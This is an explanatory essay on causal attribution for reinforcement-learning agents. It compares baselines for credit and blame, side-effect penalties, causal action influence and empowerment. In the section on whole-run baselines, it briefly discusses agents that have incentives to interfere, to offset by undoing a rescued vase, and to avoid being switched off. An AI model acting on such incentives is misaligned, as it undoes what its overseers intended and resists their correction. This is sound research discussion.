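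There is also evidence that the ranking doesn't fully capture how people judge causes. *Following the FAD* describes experiments on variations of a simple scenario in which ordinary judgements did not match Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, and suggests repairing the theory by treating everyday claims about causes as claims about responsibility. These results are a problem for the theory only as a description of how people talk. An engineer who wants to know what a robot changed needs to know which baseline is in use, but that baseline doesn't have to match popular opinion.

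### Five baselines for one action

Work on agents mostly replaces the ranking with a single number for what would normally have happened. We subtract it from what did happen, and the difference is the action's score. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, write the effect of an event x on an outcome Y as

Yˣ − β

where Yˣ is the value of Y when x happens and β is the value that Y would normally take. They leave the choice of β to the user.

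Let Y be the number of cells that the box moves in one step on a dry floor. The robot is next to the box, so Y is 1 if it pushes and 0 if it stays or retreats. We could choose β in at least five ways:

- Doing nothing: replay the step with an action that counts as doing nothing. For the robot this is "stay", so β = 0.
- The average over all actions: replay the step with every action and take the mean. The robot has three actions and one of them moves the box, so β = 1/3.
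- The most common outcome: replay the step with every action and take the result that comes up most often. Two of the three actions leave the box in place, so β = 0.
- The agent's own policy: take the mean again, but weight each action by how often the agent chooses it in this state. For the robot's original policy, which pushes half the time, β = 1/2.
- A fixed reference policy: weight the actions by how often some other policy chooses them. If an older controller pushed 20% of the time, β = 0.2.

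| Baseline | Normal displacement | Score for "push" | Score for "stay" or "retreat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average over three actions | 1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Most common outcome over three actions | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Own policy, pushes 50% of the time | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Own policy, pushes 90% of the time | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Older controller, pushes 20% of the time | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

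In every row, the robot makes the same push in the same corridor and moves the box one cell, but the scores range from 0.1 to 1.

Doing nothing is the simplest choice and often the one people have in mind. But many agents have no action that amounts to doing nothing; a drone, for example, falls if it stops its rotors.

The average over all actions needs no such action, but it gives "stay" a score of −1/3, as if staying had moved the box back a third of a cell. The box can't move a third of a cell, so the average doesn't describe a world that could have occurred, and Halpern and Hitchcock couldn't use it as a witness. The average also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If we split "retreat" into "retreat slowly" and "retreat quickly", the average falls to 1/4 and the score for pushing rises to 3/4, even though the robot can't do anything new.

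The most common outcome is always something that could have happened, but a small change in behavior can make this baseline jump. If we count outcomes in the robot's logs instead of counting actions, the baseline is 0 for a robot that pushes 49% of the time and 1 for a robot that pushes 51% of the time. At exactly 50%, the two outcomes tie, so the baseline is undefined. This method also works poorly for outcomes measured on a fine scale, because the same exact value might never occur twice.

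If the agent's own policy is the baseline, actions the agent usually takes earn it little credit or blame. A robot that pushes 90% of the time gets only 0.1 for a push, and one that always pushes gets 0. If somebody's foot were in cell 3, a robot that always runs over feet would get no blame for running over it, while one that did so for the first time would get nearly all the blame.

This conflicts with how we judge people. Beebee describes a man who ignores his dog's eye disease until the dog goes blind. We think his neglect caused the blindness even if he always neglects his dog. In Beebee's view, common sense rejects the idea that somebody could be so negligent that their negligence had no effects. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar question from Livengood, about whether the unreliable neighbour could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect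 that the neighbour would be just as culpable, but that people would assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a neighbour.

The agent's own policy is a sensible baseline for a different question, whether this action departed from what the agent usually does. If a robot that has cleared the same doorway every morning fails to today, an engineer will want to know what changed.

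A fixed reference policy avoids the problem of habit because the baseline stays the same when the agent changes. With the older controller as the baseline, every push scores 0.8, whether the new robot pushes rarely or always. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, use a random policy as the reference. For a given step, they compare the episode's expected reward when the agent takes its chosen action with the expected reward when it acts at random, leaving the rest of its policy unchanged. In 20 grid worlds with lava, they kept the agent's highest-ranked decisions and replaced the others with random actions. This preserved reward about as well as using an earlier ranking based on correlations.

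A high score on this measure means that choosing at random would have been bad at that moment. Any safe move next to lava will score well, including one that a better agent wouldn't have made. To find out whether the agent did better than a competent driver or nurse would have, we need to write down that person's policy and use it as the reference.

None of these baselines solves preemption. When a backup controller is ready to push, every action has the same outcome, so the main program's push scores 0 in every row of the table unless we hold the backup's inaction fixed.

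### The advantage as a measure of blame

If the outcome is the return, and the baseline is the agent's own policy, Corcoll and colleagues' formula becomes

Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the advantage, which many learning algorithms compute anyway, so it can serve as a measure of credit or blame.

With two steps left on the dry floor, pushing had an advantage of 3/8, while staying scores −1/8 and retreating −5/8. If we instead use a random action as the baseline for the first step, the normal return is 1/2, the mean of the action values 1, 1/2 and 0. Pushing then scores 1/2, staying 0 and retreating −1/2. Changing the baseline therefore changes staying from slightly worse than normal to neutral.

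The problem of habit is clearest with the advantage. If a policy always chooses the same action in a given state, V equals the Q of that action and the advantage is 0. A fully trained agent that never varies its behaviour would therefore get no credit or blame for anything it did.

The advantage also averages over chance outcomes. Suppose the robot has one step left on the slippery floor, where a push works 80% of the time. Then Q is 0.8 for a push, V is 0.4 and the advantage is 0.4. The push gets this advantage even on a run where the wheels spun and the robot earned nothing.

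We could try to fix this by using the reward the robot actually received. A push that worked would then score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a push that failed would score −0.4. But −0.4 is also the score for staying, so the robot that tried and slipped gets as much blame as the robot that didn't try.

The correct fix is to compute the baseline with the same noise as the actual run. If the wheels gripped, the robot's policy would have earned 1/2 on average with the same grip, so the push scores 1/2. If they spun, no action would have earned anything, so the push scores 0. Over many runs, these scores average 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, which is the advantage.

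### The agent and the bomb

Corcoll and colleagues show with an example why doing nothing can be a bad baseline. An agent in a grid stands near a bomb that is about to explode. It loses health if it stays or moves left, but escapes if it moves right. With "do nothing" as the baseline, an agent that stays gets a score of 0 for the health loss, although it could have escaped.

One way to choose what would normally have happened is to take the average over all actions, approximated with a neural network. Health doesn't normally change, so if the agent stays or moves left, the formula should attribute the loss of health to the agent. If the agent moves right, the formula should attribute only the change in position to the agent. The explosion happens whatever the agent does, so the formula should never attribute it to the agent.

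The last of these verdicts follows from the formula. The bomb explodes under every action, so the average is an explosion and the difference is 0. The verdicts about health don't follow. Suppose the agent has the three actions named in the example and the blast costs 1 unit of health. The average change in health is −2/3, which gives these scores:

| Action | Change in health | Score against the average |
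|---|---|---|
| Move left | −1 | −1/3 |
| Stay | −1 | −1/3 |
| Move right | 0 | +2/3 |

Under the formula, the normal outcome is a loss of two thirds of a unit. The agent that stays therefore gets only a third of the blame for its injury, and the agent that escapes gets credit for merely keeping its health.

In their experiments, Corcoll and colleagues use a threshold to turn the predicted scores into yes-or-no answers. A threshold of 1/2 works for the box, since the push counts as having moved it and "stay" doesn't count as having done anything. With the same threshold in the bomb example, the escape counts but the injury doesn't. No threshold can give the intended answer there, because the escape has the larger score.

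The result improves if the agent has more exits. If it can also escape by moving up or down, the average change in health is −2/5, an injury scores −3/5 and an escape scores +2/5. A threshold of 1/2 then gives the intended answer. But the agent's responsibility for standing next to a bomb then falls as the number of exits falls, which might be defensible if a single exit is hard to find but is harder to defend if the exit is obvious.

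Corcoll and colleagues want a baseline of no change in health. We could get it from the most common outcome over five actions, or from the whole game, in which health stays the same at most steps. We could also get it from a rule that an agent should avoid injuries it can easily avoid. This seems closest to their reasoning, since they want to attribute the loss to the agent if it "could have been easily avoided". Such a rule sets the baseline by what is required of the agent, and an average over actions can't tell us what is required.

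### Baselines for a whole run

So far the baseline has covered one action. To judge a whole run, we must also decide when the imagined alternative begins. Researchers who want agents to avoid side effects have studied this choice most closely, because a bad baseline gives the agent bad incentives.

Methods for avoiding side effects usually subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. The penalty grows with the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures that distance by how much harder it has become to reach other states, so an agent loses more reward for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The paper compares three baselines.

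The first choice is the starting state. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent's only task is to reach a square across the room. Once the sushi is eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized for this. So it has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

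The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

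The third baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it.

The robot and the box show how these baselines differ as measures of influence. The table gives the box's displacement relative to each baseline at the end of two steps:

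| What happened | Starting state | Nothing from the start | Nothing at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pushed, then stayed | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The robot stayed twice, and a worker pushed the box at step 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot stayed, then pushed | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Using the starting state as the baseline credits the robot with the worker's push, so it measures change in the world rather than the robot's influence. The "nothing from the start" baseline measures the influence of everything the robot did, while "nothing at the last step" measures the influence of a single action. To get the robot's total effect from the last column, we have to add up the scores from all the steps. The total for the first run is 1, because the push at step 1 scored 1 when it happened.

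Adding up the steps misses effects that take time to appear. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline for that later step already includes the break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures at each step, one in which the agent takes its action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that step on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

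The same group later found a gap in this comparison of futures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the future where it does nothing more. Once the door is open, leaving it open counts as doing nothing, so the agent has already received the penalty and gains nothing by closing the door. With the "nothing from the start" baseline, the agent does have a reason to close the door, because in that world the door never opened.

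For this reason Krakovna and colleagues now recommend starting the imagined inaction at the beginning, which brings offsetting back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that some offsetting is good and some is bad. We want the agent to close the door, which undoes a step on the way to the goal, but not to put the vase back on the belt, which undoes the result we wanted. The baselines proposed so far either permit both or remove the incentive for both.

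One suggested remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that earns a reward at every step also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the imagined inaction starts a limited time before the present. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse changes it made long before. This seems sensible, because people may have planned around the older changes. However, the designer must choose how far back the inaction starts, and the agent can still cause harm that appears after that much time has passed.

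All these proposals assume that doing nothing is an acceptable default. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway would crash if the program driving it did nothing, so they want the baseline to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, want the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, and they don't count the bad results of the default as the agent's side effects. This is again the difference between what is usual and what is required. If a self-driving program takes over at full speed and then does nothing, the crash is not a side effect under Krakovna and colleagues' baseline, but the program caused it under a baseline of safe driving.

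Krakovna and colleagues also use the baseline to define interference. An agent interferes if it departs from the baseline policy for a purpose other than its task. To test whether a penalty encourages interference, they remove the task reward and check whether any policy then does better than the baseline policy. The definition is precise once someone has chosen a baseline policy, but they leave that choice to future work.

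### Is the baseline a fact about the world?

Beebee thinks that what is normal can't be part of what makes a causal claim true. Suppose Flora often does favours for her neighbours but always stops after a month. She waters their orchids for 30 days, then stops, and the orchids die. Not watering them was abnormal compared with the previous 30 days but normal compared with her other favours. Beebee sees no principled way to choose between these comparisons, so if causation depended on normality, there would be no fact about whether Flora caused the orchids to die. Moral and legal norms are no better, because most philosophers think causal facts don't depend on human rules.

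Beebee's own solution is that failures to act are never causes. We can still explain the death of the orchids by saying that Flora didn't water them, because an explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming one of its causes. Other philosophers count every such failure, including the Queen's, as a cause. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* describes the egalitarian view that everything an effect depends on is equally a cause. On this view, the flow of electricity to your laptop caused your email to go out just as much as your click on "send" did, and we mention the click because it is more interesting.

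Halpern and Hitchcock treat the equations of a causal model as factual. Once we have chosen suitable variables, the correct answer about what would happen under each intervention doesn't depend on anybody's values. Claims about actual causes serve a narrower purpose: we use them after the event to assign responsibility or decide what to change. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms can affect these claims, as long as people defend the norms they use. For example, a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm must also argue for the baseline.

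Among the proposals in between, Kaiserman's replaces the ranking of worlds with a single default. We take a set of incompatible events that includes the one that happened, find the most normal member and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred if that event had happened instead. This is close to how the score of an action works. Kaiserman's test gives a definite answer for each set, but we still have to decide what goes into the set and what "most normal" means. Other proposals put the information about what is normal into the model itself, according to *The Metaphysics of Causation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The modeller then still has to choose what counts as normal.

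For an agent whose model we know, the dispute matters less than it seems, because we can state the baseline in the question. The answer to "How much further did the box move than it would have if the robot had stayed?" is 1. The answer to "How much further did it move than it does on average in this position?" is 0.1 for a robot that pushes 90% of the time. Beebee and Halpern could accept both answers. Neither depends on anyone's opinion, though the second depends on how often the robot pushes.

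People could still disagree about which question to ask after an accident, and those involved won't be neutral. A manufacturer whose robots have always driven too fast would benefit from proposing the robot's own policy as the baseline, while a person hit by one of the robots would propose the speed limit.

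## Having caused an effect and being able to cause it

Whether the robot moved the box is one question, and whether it could have moved the box is another. The answers often agree, which makes it easy to use a measure of one as if it measured the other. Suppose the main program chooses the robot's action for a single step on the dry floor:

| Situation | Did the program's action move the box? | Could another action have changed where the box ended up? |
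|---|---|---|
| Next to the box, pushes | Yes | Yes |
| Next to the box, stays | No | Yes |
| One cell further back, pushes | No | No |
| Next to the box, pushes, backup controller on | Yes | No |

A robot that stays next to the box could move it but doesn't. Under the but-for test, staying there is a cause of the box not moving, so the test doesn't separate having caused an effect from being able to cause it. In 2021, two groups ran into this problem while trying to reward agents for affecting the things around them, so they would learn faster in tasks where success is rare. Corcoll and colleagues tried to isolate the changes an action made. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the agent could change, whatever it did.

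### Predicting the world with and without the action

Corcoll and colleagues' formula subtracts what would normally have happened from what did. A robot with a camera can't replay every moment with every action, so they trained a neural network to estimate the two parts from recorded images. Their Controlled Effects Network (CEN) predicts the change e between one image and the next as the sum of two outputs:

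- The normal branch sees only the current image and outputs n.
- The controlled branch sees the image and the action and outputs c.

Training minimizes this loss, averaged over pixels and recorded steps:

(c + n − e)² + α(n − e)²

The first term makes the two outputs add up to the change that occurred. With this term alone, the controlled branch could predict the whole change, since it has all the information. The second term, with weight α, pushes the normal branch to predict as much of the change as possible by itself.

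The normal branch isn't given the robot's action, so it minimizes its average squared error by predicting the mean change under whatever policy gathered the data. The controlled branch predicts the rest of the change. If the data come from random play, the baseline is the plain average over actions that the formula calls for. If they come from a robot that usually pushes, the baseline is the average under that robot's policy, and a push gets little credit. Corcoll and colleagues recognize this and recommend varied data, ideally from a random policy.

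The choice of α matters in practice, although with enough data and a large enough network it shouldn't, because the same pair of outputs minimizes both terms. The final choice was 0.01, and in one game larger values made the network attribute changes to the agent on steps when the agent had changed nothing.

Neither branch receives the next image, so CEN, like the advantage, estimates an action's expected effect. To learn what a particular push did on the slippery floor, we still have to check whether the box moved.

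### How well the network found controlled changes

Corcoll and colleagues trained CEN on 500,000 steps of random play and tested it on four games. In Spiders, the agent shares a small grid with a spider that moves at random. In Clusters, it pushes coloured boxes towards matching blocks. In Lights, it presses buttons that switch on lights some distance away. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, it has to avoid a skull.

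In one test, they kept only those changed pixels that CEN attributed to the agent, and trained a simple classifier to work out from them how each object had changed. This should be easy for objects the agent controls and hard for the others. They compared CEN with the Attentive Dynamics Model, which guesses the agent's action from the images and treats the patches it relies on as controlled. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many detections were right with how many real cases the classifier found:

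| Game | Object | Under the agent's control? | CEN | Attentive Dynamics Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Agent | Yes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Spiders | Spider | No | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters | Agent | Yes | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Clusters | Box | Yes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights | Agent | Yes | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Lights | Button | Yes | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Lights | Light | Yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Agent | Yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
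| Montezuma's Revenge | Skull | No | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The rows for boxes and lights are the interesting ones because a model that only has to predict the action can use the agent's direction of movement and ignore the box it pushed, while CEN has to account for the box too. The Clusters scores were erratic, though, with a spread of about 0.4 around each average.

This test can't show whether CEN wrongly credits an agent that stays next to a box. An unmoved box leaves no changed pixels, so the classifier gets no input there, whatever CEN outputs. A perfectly trained CEN would probably make that mistake. Clusters has five actions, so under random play an adjacent box moves about one time in five, and CEN's output for staying is minus a fifth of the usual pixel change when the box moves. Corcoll and colleagues counted a pixel as controlled if the output passed 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and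 a fifth of any clearly visible change is more than that.

They also compared CEN's output with the ground truth pixel by pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge they could compute the ground truth by saving the game and trying all ten actions from the same moment. They trained the network with the average outcome as the baseline, but graded it with the most common outcome as the baseline. The grading baseline seems better here, because under it an agent that stays next to a box has no effect on the box.

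To test whether CEN helps an agent explore, it was built into Never Give Up, a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it hasn't yet met in the current episode. The original method measures novelty with a network that predicts actions. In an empty room, agents using the original method stayed near the walls and corners, where actions are hard to predict, while agents using the CEN version covered the room more evenly. In Clusters, with rewards only at the end of an episode, a standard learning algorithm without a bonus failed to learn the task in the time given. Agents using the original Never Give Up learned to place one box, while those using the CEN version soon learned to move boxes and earned a high reward. Here CEN learned from the agent's own experience, so its baseline shifted as the agent improved.

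Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, also compare two predictions, but with inaction as the baseline. Their robot predicts one video of what will happen if it takes a candidate action and another if it doesn't, scores both for progress on the task, and uses the difference to train its policy. They do this because comparing candidates only with each other can mislead. If every candidate moves the gripper away from the object, the least bad one still looks good. If an action scores too low, the robot generates a second one and blends the two.

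This system succeeded on 74.2% of trials in RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 71.5% for the best earlier system it was compared with. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, it reached 99.8% against 98.5%. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the inaction baseline contributed. The robot makes the comparison with inaction before it acts, so the resulting score measures a predicted effect, as with CEN.

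### Deriving causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues decided against comparing an action with what would normally have happened, because the normal outcome can be hard to compute when others are acting too, and some agents have no action that leaves the world alone. They used the but-for test instead and accepted that it counts every action close to an object as a cause of the object's position. They concluded that "we cannot differentiate whether individual actions are causes or not" and that they could tell only whether the agent has influence in its present state.

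Seitzer and colleagues' measure, causal action influence (CAI), starts from a causal graph of one step. A graph that covers all possible states needs an arrow from the action A to every object, because the agent might affect any of them at some point. In a given state s, most of these arrows are inactive. Seitzer and colleagues say the agent is in control of an object in s if the arrow from A to the object's next state S′ is active. They prove that the arrow is active exactly when S′ depends statistically on A in that state.

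The agent can choose its actions in any way that gives each one some chance of being taken. If two actions give the object's possible outcomes different probabilities, any policy that sometimes takes each of them will reveal the difference. Seitzer and colleagues therefore pick actions uniformly at random.

The usual measure of dependence is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. It compares how often each action and outcome occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

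I(S′; A | s) = Σ p(s′, a | s) log₂ [p(s′, a | s) / (p(s′ | s) π(a))], summing over actions a and next states s′

Since p(s′, a | s) = π(a) p(s′ | s, a), the π(a) inside the logarithm cancels. Grouping the terms by action gives

CAI(s) = Σ π(a) D(a), where D(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)]

D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the outcome of action a differs from the mix of outcomes over all actions. CAI is the average of D(a) over the actions.

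For the robot next to the box on the dry floor, the box moves under one action out of three:

| Action | Result for the box | Chance of that result over all actions | D(a) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Moves | 1/3 | log₂ 3 = 1.585 |
| Stay | Doesn't move | 2/3 | log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 |
| Retreat | Doesn't move | 2/3 | log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 |

The average, 0.918 bits, is the CAI of the state, so it is the same whether the robot then pushes, stays or retreats. If the robot starts one cell further back, none of its actions can move the box in one step, and CAI is 0.

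The separate terms don't show whether an individual action made a difference, since staying gets 0.585 bits even though it moves nothing. Each term measures how unusual an action's result is among the available actions, which has little to do with whether anything moved. If the robot could push gently, push hard or stay, each push would get 0.585 bits and staying would get 1.585.

An action can still have caused the outcome when CAI is 0. When the backup controller is on, the box moves whatever the main program does, so CAI is 0 even though the program's push moved the box. CAI can also be 0 when the outcome depends partly on chance. If the robot can only push low or high, and the position of the load sliding around inside the box determines which push works, each push may be equally likely to move the box. CAI is then 0, even though the choice of push determined whether the box moved on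 every run.

### Noise, and the choice of actions

We can also write CAI as a difference between two entropies, where entropy is uncertainty in bits:

CAI(s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

This is the uncertainty about the object before we know the action, minus the uncertainty after we know it. On the slippery floor, the difference is 0.837 − 0.241 = 0.596 bits, so the robot has less influence there than on the dry floor.

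*Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only the first of the two entropies, the uncertainty about the next state. It treats this as the most influence that any action could have in the current state, which avoids estimating the effect of each action. The two measures are equal if the current state and action fully determine the next state. Otherwise the simpler measure also counts noise, so a spider wandering at random would make a state look important even if the agent couldn't affect the spider.

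The size of CAI depends on how we list and weight the actions. Splitting "retreat" into a slow and a quick version lowers the dry-floor figure from 0.918 to 0.811 bits. Weighting the actions by how often they are taken by a robot that pushes 90% of the time lowers it to 0.469 bits. These choices don't change whether CAI is above 0, so that is safer to report than its size.

A robotic arm has infinitely many possible movements, so Seitzer and colleagues draw K of them at random, usually 64, and estimate

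CAI(s) ≈ (1/K) Σᵢ KL[ p(s′ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(s′ | s, aₖ) ]

where KL is the same divergence as in D(a). A neural network predicts the object's next position for each sampled action as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The average of the 64 curves stands in for the mix of outcomes over all actions, and the estimate measures how far a typical curve lies from that average. If the network's predictions are right, the estimate approaches the true value from below as K grows.

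### What the measure detected and how it sped up learning

Seitzer and colleagues tested whether CAI could pick out the states in which an agent had control. One test was a simple sliding game, and the other was FetchPickAndPlace, a simulated arm that has to move an object to a target. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random state with control above a random state without it, so guessing would score 0.5:

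| Method | Sliding game | FetchPickAndPlace |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Contact between agent and object | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The contact method did worse partly because it detects whether the arm touched the object, while the test was whether the arm could have. For the arm, Seitzer and colleagues counted a state as one of control if the object was within reach in one step, which they worked out from a table of the arm's movements from 133,000 starting positions. The contact method was therefore marked wrong whenever the arm could have touched the object but didn't. It may well be the better guide to whether the arm did move the object.

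CAI also missed some states in which the arm hovered close to the object. It performed worse on data from random play, where the arm had control in only 3.3% of the steps.

The gains in learning were large by the standards of 2021. With CAI as its only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When CAI was added to the task reward as a bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than with a strong standard method. Seitzer and colleagues also used the separate terms D(a) to choose which actions to try, which roughly halved the experience needed. Replaying episodes with high CAI more often made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than an established replay method. With the bonus, action selection and replay method combined, the arm succeeded 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes.

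It makes sense for an exploration bonus to measure what the agent could do. A learning robot should spend time near the box even if its first few pushes miss. The bonus doesn't have to identify which action moved the box, because the learning algorithm will use the task reward to determine that.

The method needs a good model of how objects move, and Seitzer and colleagues found that neural networks sometimes failed to learn the link between actions and objects. Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAIMAN*, had the same trouble when they used CAI to teach a four-legged robot to push a box. They built in a simple rule, that the box moves if the robot is close and walking towards it, and had a network learn corrections to the rule. In simulation, the robot learned to push the box around walls when it had both the rule and the network, but not when it had only one of them. The trained robot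 then pushed a real 5.5-kilogram box without further training.

Yuan and colleagues also restricted the sampled actions to speeds that the robot could reach within one step. The program can command the robot to run at full speed from a standstill, but the robot cannot reach that speed in one step, so counting the command would overstate the robot's influence.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is an older measure of what an agent could do. It is the most information that the agent's actions could carry about a future state, across all ways of choosing those actions. CAI instead assumes that actions are chosen at random, which makes it easier to compute, and it measures influence on one object at a time.

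The robot on the dry floor shows both differences. If we look only at the box, the robot can send the most information by pushing half the time, which gives 1 bit instead of 0.918. If we look at the whole state, the three actions lead to three different combinations of robot and box positions, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Part of that is the robot's influence over its own position.

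The policy that sends the most information needn't resemble anything the agent does, so a robot that has never pushed anything has the same empowerment next to the box as one that always pushes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to people working alongside a robot, and uses the hypothetical policy to score a state, not to predict the person's behaviour.

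Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish this potential empowerment from effective empowerment, which measures how much a particular set of skills influences where the agent ends up. They compare a hiker who stays on a peak, from which many trails lead down, with a hiker who walks down one trail or another. The first is "being in control" and the second is "actively exerting control". Many methods that teach agents skills maximize effective empowerment, although some are described in terms of empowerment in general.

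Effective empowerment is an average over many possible runs, so it doesn't measure what the agent caused in a particular run. It can show that a hiker's choice of trail usually determines which valley the hiker reaches. It can't show whether that choice was why the hiker reached this valley today, because a landslide may have closed all the other trails.

High empowerment doesn't always make an agent better prepared for a new task. Ji and colleagues prove that it guarantees some ability to adapt if there are finitely many states and no kind of reward is more likely than another. With continuous states, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and be almost useless for a later task. The same can happen with finitely many states if some kinds of reward are more likely than others. This matters for projects like *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), which trains agents to seek states from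 which they can strongly influence the future.

### When the action and the outcome share a cause

Actions can share information with an outcome without causing it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a dealer who draws cards and stacks them on a table while a robot, which never touches the cards, waves left for red and right for black. After k cards, anyone who looks at the stack can work out all k of the robot's actions, so the actions and the stack share k bits of information.

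Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between two processes, can go wrong in a similar way. It measures how much the past of one process helps to predict the next state of another when the other's own past is already known. Suppose a robot waves whenever a bell rings, and a worker moves a box at the same signal. The wave helps to predict the box's movement, because the box's own past doesn't include the bell. CAI resembles a one-step transfer entropy, but it conditions on the whole current state, including the bell. Once we know that the bell rang, the wave no longer helps to predict the box's movement.

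This works only if the state includes everything that affects both the action and the object. Seitzer and colleagues assume that it does. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) shows that if a hidden factor drives both the agent's actions and an irrelevant sensor reading, that reading can share more information with the actions than a reading the agent controls.

Their remedy is to experiment. They record 80 runs under an ordinary policy and 80 with random actions, and test whether each reading fluctuates differently in the two sets. Readings that the actions can't affect should behave the same in both. They then train an agent on the readings that pass, and compare it with agents trained on other selections. The table shows the average return at the hardest level of three simulated tasks:

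| Readings used | Walker | Cheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 414 | 63 | 8 |
| Chosen by mutual information | 87 | 33 | 13 |
| Chosen by conditional mutual information | 81 | 62 | 9 |
| Chosen by random actions | 842 | 436 | 907 |
| Only those the agent truly controls | 785 | 472 | 925 |

Conditioning on the state barely helped, so estimates of CAI from an agent's ordinary experience may be biased. Seitzer and colleagues used random actions in their formula but trained the network it relies on with all the agent's data, because that worked better in practice despite the possible bias.

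The experiment by Liu and colleagues uses a broader criterion for control than CAI does. It finds the readings that the agent can affect at some point in the task, so it would list the box's position as controllable even while the robot was at the other end of the corridor.

### Learning only from runs in which something happened

For some purposes, we need to know whether an agent did affect an object, not just whether it could. A common way to learn from failure is to pretend afterwards that the result was the goal. If a robot was supposed to push a block to the door but pushed it to the window, it can still learn how to push blocks to windows. But if it never touched the block, this method rewards it for leaving the block where it was.

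Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relabel only those runs in which the robot affected the block, either directly or through another object. They detect an effect by asking whether the block would have moved differently if the robot or the other object hadn't been there. CAI couldn't identify these runs, because it would also be high in a run where the arm hovers next to the block and could move it at every step but never does.

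In simulated pushing, air hockey and kitchen tasks, agents using this filter learned up to four times as efficiently as agents using existing methods. Chuck and colleagues expect it to help less in tasks such as walking, where the goal isn't to affect other objects. In the tasks where they tried a learned detector, agents did about as well as they did with the simulator's record of which objects had touched, and sometimes better. They suggest that the detector may leave out contacts too slight to matter.

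## Which objects mattered in a given state

To decide whether a robot affected a block, it helps to know which nearby objects contributed to the block's movement. The HP definition tends to include all of them. Chuck and colleagues (2024) show why with a one-dimensional world where positions run from 0 to 100. A pusher at 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52. An obstacle is behind them at 20.

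An obstacle at 51 would have stopped the block, so the obstacle's position counts as a cause however far away it actually was. A ranking of worlds by normality could exclude the world with the obstacle at 51, but writing such a ranking is impractical with many objects and continuous positions. Chuck and colleagues try to get the same result from the environment's dynamics. The obstacle could have been at 10, 30 or 90 without changing what happened to the block, and they use this independence to rule it out as a cause.

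### Dividing up the possible states

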